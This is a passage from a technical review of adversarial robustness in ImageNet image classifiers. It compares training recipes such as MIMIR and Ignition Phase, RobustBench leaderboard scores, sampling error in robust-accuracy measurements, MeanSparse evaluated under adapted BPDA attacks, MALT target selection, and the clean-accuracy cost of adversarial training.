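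A third APGD step raised the ViT-S only from 46.10% to 46.16%. The model also did better than the ViT-S of Singh and colleagues, which has the same input layer, under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2 (49.1% compared with 37.5%). Adding a ConvStem raised their result to 50.4%.

The ℓ∞ advantage largely disappears on other architectures. The table gives AutoAttack scores in percent for MIMIR and the best earlier result on each network, with adversarial epochs in brackets.

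| Network | Earlier recipe | MIMIR |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0 (300) | 46.2 (300) |
| ViT-B | 53.5 (300) | 54.3 (300) |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 48.1 (300) | 48.4 (300) |
| ViT-B with ConvStem | 54.7 (250) | 55.1 (300) |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6 (300) | 48.8 (300) |
| Swin-B | 56.2 (300) | 55.9 (150) |
| Swin-L | 59.6 (300) | 59.7 (100) |

Xu and colleagues compare their ViT-B with weaker networks and omit the one from Rebuffi and colleagues, which it beats by only 0.8 points. For the two ConvStem networks, the table shows the better of two MIMIR versions. The other version was no better than the earlier recipe for ViT-S and worse for ViT-B. The Swin results are more useful as evidence of faster training, because they match the earlier scores with a half and a third of the adversarial epochs, although the 800 epochs of pretraining beforehand reduce this saving.

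An attack that also targeted the mutual information was barely stronger than ordinary PGD. However, the paper reports PGD scores of both 42.4% and 54.6% for a ViT-S apparently trained and tested in the same way, so its AutoAttack scores are safer to rely on.

### "Ignition Phase": normal training for the first 20 epochs

A much simpler option is to begin the run with normal training. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the first 20 of 100 adversarial epochs with normal ones. They tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the MNIST handwritten digits, but not on ImageNet. Robustness rose quickly after the switch to adversarial training, within about 5 epochs for convolutional networks and 10 for a ViT-S.

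Final robustness was about the same as with adversarial training throughout. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, clean accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.0% while AutoAttack accuracy stayed at 36.2%. AutoAttack accuracy fell from 16.6% to 16.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 48.7% to 46.5% on MNIST. These are weak baselines, as the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 on *RobustBench* has 49.25% at the same budget.

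Wang and colleagues also varied the share of normal training:

| Normal epochs out of 100 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 67.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 68.1 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 40.1 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 40.1 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 35.1 |

Up to 30 epochs of normal training did no harm. The paper explains this with an error bound that grows as the training data shift from one round to the next. It suggests that normal training reduces this shift in the network's features, but does not measure the shift. A simpler explanation is that the network can learn its basic features from clean images with less computation, which also fits the results with normally trained starting weights on ImageNet.

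The saving would be smaller on ImageNet. With the 20-step attack, 20 normal epochs cut training time by 17%. With a two-step attack, an adversarial epoch takes three times as much compute as a normal one, so the same change would save about 13%. The 2016 Inception recipe already began with a short phase of normal training, and lengthening that phase lowered accuracy under large perturbations.

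## Robust accuracy records from 2018 to 2026 and how far they can be compared

Between 2020 and 2025, published robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, rose from 38.1% to 71.54%. Better recipes account for part of the rise, but the networks also became up to fifteen times larger, and the most recent ones were trained on far more images. Most earlier scores came from weaker attacks or a larger budget, so they belong in a separate table.

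### Two series of scores

The first table lists the best results from before AutoAttack became the usual test.

| Year | Network | Attack and budget | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ResNet-101 with adversarial logit pairing | Targeted, up to 10 steps, 16/255 | 30.2 |
| 2018 | ResNet-152 with feature denoising | Targeted, 2,000 steps, 16/255 | 42.6 |
| 2019 | ResNet-638 | Targeted, 2,000 steps, 16/255 | 46.7 |
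| 2019 | ResNet-152 with local linearity regularization | Untargeted, 4/255 | 47.0 |
| 2020 | EfficientNet-L1 with a smooth activation | PGD, 4/255 | 58.6 |

The test changed along with the networks, so these scores do not measure steady progress. The 30.2% is weak evidence of robustness, because a retrained network of the same kind fell to 2.1% under 2,000 attack steps. The two results from 2019 are almost equal, but one was measured with a perturbation budget four times as large and the other against a harder kind of attack.

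The second table contains only AutoAttack scores at 4/255. Its last column shows whether each network was on *RobustBench*'s list of downloadable models in May 2026.

| Year | Network | Parameters (millions) | Images beyond ImageNet | Robust (%) | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 69 | None | 38.1 | Yes |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 104 | None | 47.6 | Yes |
| 2022 | ViT-B, heavy augmentation | 86 | None | 53.5 | No |
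| 2023 | Swin-L | 197 | Probably ImageNet-21K, for the starting weights | 59.6 | Yes |
| 2024 | ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 1,013 | About 1.3 billion from the web | 71.0 | No |
| 2025 | Network of Juntao Wu, Ke Wang and colleagues | – | Synthetic | 71.54 | No |

Two sets of measurements help to connect the tables. Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on the denoising network, the best of 2018, using the 1,000 images of their benchmark, ARES-Bench, and found 41.0% accuracy. Reznik and colleagues later tested the Wide-ResNet-50-2, which led the leaderboard in 2020, on the same images and found 40.0%. With a gap of only ten images, the denoising network was about as robust as the Wide-ResNet-50-2, even though it had been trained on much larger perturbations.

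Reznik and colleagues list both PGD and AutoAttack scores on the same 1,000 images for 21 adversarially trained networks. The AutoAttack score is always lower, by 1.1 to 6.0 points and by 2.9 on average. If the EfficientNet-L1 of 2020 fits this pattern, its 58.6% under PGD corresponds to about 53% to 57% under AutoAttack, well above the 47.6% that led the leaderboard in 2022. The second table therefore probably understates what adversarial training could already achieve in 2020.

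### What the leaderboard lists

The highest ImageNet robust accuracy on *RobustBench*'s list is 59.68%, for a Swin-L trained with MIMIR, which first trains the network to reconstruct attacked images. The Swin-L of Liu and colleagues follows with 59.56%, a difference of six images. The list includes neither of the two networks with scores above 70%.

The downloadable list leaves out a few models that the public leaderboard includes. But *VanillaBench*, a study published in July 2026, covered all 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard and reported a highest AutoAttack score of 62.12%, so the 71.0% result from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* was also missing from the leaderboard. Its absence doesn't count against the result, because researchers have to submit their own models and a network can be absent simply because nobody submitted it. The leaderboard is reliable for comparing the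 networks on it, but its top score is not the best published result.

### One network, several scores

The Swin-L of Liu and colleagues has at least four published scores at 4/255, all from strong attacks on the same weights.

| Test | Images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES-Bench, AutoAttack | 1,000 | 79.7 | 62.3 |
| RobustBench, AutoAttack | 5,000 | 78.9 | 59.6 |
| RobustBench images, newer software, AutoAttack | 5,000 | 79.2 | 59.9 |
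| RobustBench images, newer software, MALT attack | 5,000 | 79.2 | 59.8 |

The largest difference, 2.7 points, comes from the choice of test images. If a network's true robust accuracy is p, its score on n randomly chosen images has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A robust accuracy near 60% has a standard error of 1.5 points when measured on 1,000 images and 0.7 points on 5,000. The difference between two scores, one from each sample size, has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the true accuracies were equal, a gap of 2.7 points or more would arise by chance in about one in nine comparisons, so sampling error alone could explain a gap of that size.

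Reznik and colleagues found that the 1,000 ARES-Bench images are somewhat easy. They tested 17 more networks from the leaderboard on these images, and all 17 scored higher than they do on RobustBench's 5,000, by 0.5 to 2.8 points and by 1.6 on average. Clean accuracy was also higher for every network, by 1.1 points on average. Chance in the choice of images could explain these increases without a systematic fault in either test. All 17 networks saw the same images, so an easy draw raises all their scores together, and an average shift of 1.6 points is about what one draw of 1,000 images produces.

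Software versions have a smaller effect. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) reports AutoAttack scores for five leaderboard networks that are 0.26 to 0.40 points higher than their official ones. The paper attributes this to newer versions of the Python libraries, and *RobustBench* warns of small fluctuations of this kind even in clean accuracy. The differences are two to three times the gap between the two leading Swin-L networks.

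### Comparing networks on the same images

A comparison on shared images is more precise than the standard error of each score suggests, because images that both networks get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. If only network A is right on b images under attack and only network B is right on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

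Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 59%. If each were tested on its own random sample of 5,000 images, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.0 point, so A's one-point lead could easily be due to chance. If both were tested on the same 5,000 images and disagreed on 500, with A right on 275 and B on 225, the standard error would be √500/5,000, or 0.45 points, and A's lead would be more than twice that.

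The 17 networks' scores can be used to check this reasoning. They rose by an average of 1.6 points on the ARES-Bench images, and the increases had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Most of the sampling error was common to all the networks and cancels out when they are compared with each other.

Even so, very small leads remain uncertain. The MIMIR Swin-L beats the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues by six images on RobustBench's images but loses by nine on the ARES-Bench images. The ConvNeXt-L of Liu and colleagues leads the version with a ConvStem by 0.8 points on the larger set but trails it by 0.4 on the smaller one. The 71.54% result leads AdvXL's ViT-g by about half a point, or some 27 images in a sample of 5,000, which is also too small a difference to settle which network is more robust.

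Published papers rarely give the number of images on which two networks disagree. Anyone could calculate it if researchers released the list of images that each network classifies correctly under attack, which would take almost no effort. None of these calculations includes the variation between training runs, which matters when judging whether one recipe is better than another. Most of the large networks were trained only once.

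### Size, data and test resolution

The networks in the AutoAttack table differ in size by a factor of almost 15, and progress looks different when size is held roughly constant. In September 2022, the best networks with about 90 to 100 million parameters scored between 47% and 48%. DeepMind's ViT-B reached 53.5% a month later, and in 2023 Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B reached 56.2% and 56.1%. Later networks of this size did not improve on these scores. MIMIR's Swin-B has 55.9%, and a ConvNeXt-B that Huang, Chen and Lin trained in 2026 with generated images and features from a diffusion model has 56.1%. The higher scores in these results came from larger networks with more data.

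Both AdvXL networks with AutoAttack scores are at least three times as large as Swin-L and were also trained on web images, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from size and how much from data.

Labels for extra data can also be misleading. *VanillaBench* counts 29 of its 30 ImageNet models as trained without additional data. The 30 include the Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L of Liu and colleagues, so at least one of these two is counted that way, although both probably started from weights trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K. Such labels usually cover the images used in adversarial training and may leave out those used in pretraining.

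Test resolution can change a score by more than most gaps between networks ranked next to each other. Testing at 320 pixels instead of 224 raised the ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem from 57.7% to 59.4%, almost level with Swin-L at 59.6%. RobustBench's rules allow the higher resolution. AdvXL's larger images may have helped its ViT-g by a similar one or two points, but that is too little to explain the ViT-g's large lead over Swin-L.

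### MeanSparse and the limits of a fixed attack

AutoAttack is the same for every network, which makes scores comparable but can also make it a poor match for an unusual defense. MeanSparse is the clearest example on ImageNet. Its developers insert an operator into a network that has already gone through adversarial training. In each channel, the operator replaces feature values close to the channel's mean with the mean itself:

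$$\mathrm{MS}(a)=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le T\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here a is the feature value, μ is the channel's mean and T is a threshold. The thresholding is meant to remove small variations that contribute little to classification but help an attacker.

The operator also removes gradients. Suppose the mean is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1 and a feature has the value 0.28. The output is 0.2, and a tiny change to the feature doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero and a gradient-based attack gets no signal about how to change this feature. But raising the feature to 0.31 would take it past the threshold, and the output would jump to 0.31. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real operator in the forward pass and substitutes a smoother function in the backward pass, for example one that passes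 the gradient through unchanged.

The table compares networks with and without MeanSparse, in percent. The last column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found.

| Network | Without, AutoAttack | With, AutoAttack | With, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.56 | 62.12 | 58.92 |
| WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Redesigned WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
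| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse appears to raise the Swin-L's robust accuracy by 2.6 points under AutoAttack, but the best known result is 0.6 points below the original network's. ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet follows the same pattern, with a best known score of 58.22% compared with 58.48% for the unmodified network. RobustBench attributes the lower CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 scores to APGD with BPDA, so an adapted attack is probably the reason on ImageNet too. The best known results show no benefit from MeanSparse, but the small deficits don't prove that it does harm, because the modified networks faced more attacks than the originals.

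The top-ranked network depends on which score is used. *VanillaBench* uses AutoAttack scores and names the MeanSparse Swin-L as the most robust ImageNet model, while *RobustBench* ranks networks by the best known score and puts it third. RobustBench's automatic warning did not flag the MeanSparse networks on CIFAR-10, probably because the gradient-free Square Attack was too weak to expose the problem. Its maintainers therefore ask for attacks adapted to particular defenses, partly to stop new defenses from becoming specialized against AutoAttack.

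### MALT and the choice of target classes

Ordinary adversarially trained networks contain no such operator, but AutoAttack could still overstate their robustness. Its targeted attacks cover only nine of the 999 wrong classes, those with the highest logits, and the easiest class to reach might not be among them.

Melamed and colleagues designed MALT to choose the nine targets better. For an image that the network assigns to class ℓ, it gives every candidate class j the score

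$$s_j=\frac{z_\ell-z_j}{\lVert\nabla z_\ell-\nabla z_j\rVert}$$

where z is a logit and ∇z is its gradient with respect to the image. The top of the fraction is how far class j is behind, and the bottom is how quickly a change to the image can close the gap. Suppose class A is 2 points behind with a gradient difference of 1, and class B is 3 points behind with a gradient difference of 3. AutoAttack would try A first. MALT gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, so it tries B first.

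This ranking is exact for a linear classifier under ℓ2 attacks. For a deep network under ℓ∞ attacks, it is a rule of thumb that works if the gradients change little within the perturbation budget. MALT computes the score for the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs APGD against the nine with the best scores. This takes about 1,900 forward and backward passes per image in the worst case, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. In timed runs on ImageNet networks, MALT was about five times faster than AutoAttack.

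On each of five ImageNet networks, MALT fooled the model on every image that AutoAttack did, plus one to three more out of 5,000. In one case, the target class that worked had only the 52nd-highest logit. Swin-L's robust accuracy fell from 59.90% under AutoAttack to 59.84% under MALT, and ranking all the classes instead of the top 100 gave the same result.

For these five networks, limiting the attack to the nine most likely classes hardly affects the score. The MeanSparse Swin-L lost 3.2 points to an attack adapted to it, about 50 times as much as the original Swin-L lost when the attack used better target classes. MALT also relies on APGD, so its results cannot rule out weaknesses that APGD misses, but they give no sign that AutoAttack seriously overstates the robustness of standard networks.

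### Larger perturbations

A score at 4/255 measures robustness at only one perturbation size. From 4/255 to 8/255, the ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem loses almost half of its robust accuracy. The plain ResNet-152 beats the 2018 denoising network at 4/255 but falls behind it at 8/255. A buyer or researcher who expects larger perturbations could therefore choose the wrong network from the usual leaderboard.

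### The cost in clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually report clean accuracy, but seldom the same architecture's accuracy after standard training. *VanillaBench* adds that comparison for the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet models, whose clean accuracy averages 73.1%.

| Normally trained reference | Reference accuracy (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best published model | 91.0 | −17.9 |
| Median of published models | 82.6 | −9.5 |
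| Same architecture | 83.1 (median) | −8.5 |

The last row comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the gap to the best published model also reflects differences in size, architecture and training data. Even this matched comparison is imperfect. It takes some baselines from the original training recipes when better ones exist, which makes the gap smaller than it should be, and it compares networks with a modified stem to the standard version.

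The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training varies widely. The largest gap between a robust network and its matched baseline is 20.5 points, and the robust network is more accurate in only one case, by 0.4 points. The average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 60.3% for those published in 2020 to 72.6% for 2022 and 77.4% for 2024, when the best normally trained model had 91.0%. AdvXL's ViT-g has 83.9%, slightly above the median for published normally trained models, but it has a billion parameters and was trained on web-scale data.

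The loss of accuracy on unaltered images matters most where attacks are rare. An 8.5-point gap means 85 extra mistakes per 1,000 of these images, whether or not anyone attacks the system.

### Agreement with human categories

One might also expect a robust network to categorize images more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L from ARES-Bench. They used an image generator and a search algorithm to produce 1,008 pictures that two of the networks confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten judgments for each picture.

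Each network matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to test it, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the networks' low scores can't be explained by the pictures being unrecognizable. The average over the four networks had to be close to 50%, because when two networks disagree, a person's choice can match only one of them. However, a network that classified the pictures as people do would have matched them on about 86% of its pictures, and none of the four stood out.

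Models agreed with people more often on images designed to make other networks disagree. On these images, 17 further leaderboard models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with participants significantly more often. However, with only 17 models, the test could detect only a correlation stronger than about 0.5, so a modest relationship could exist.

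These findings are compatible with the robust accuracy scores, because adversarial training constrains a network's predictions only within a small distance of natural photographs, and the generated pictures lie outside that range. The study included no normally trained networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training moved the categories closer to human ones or further away.
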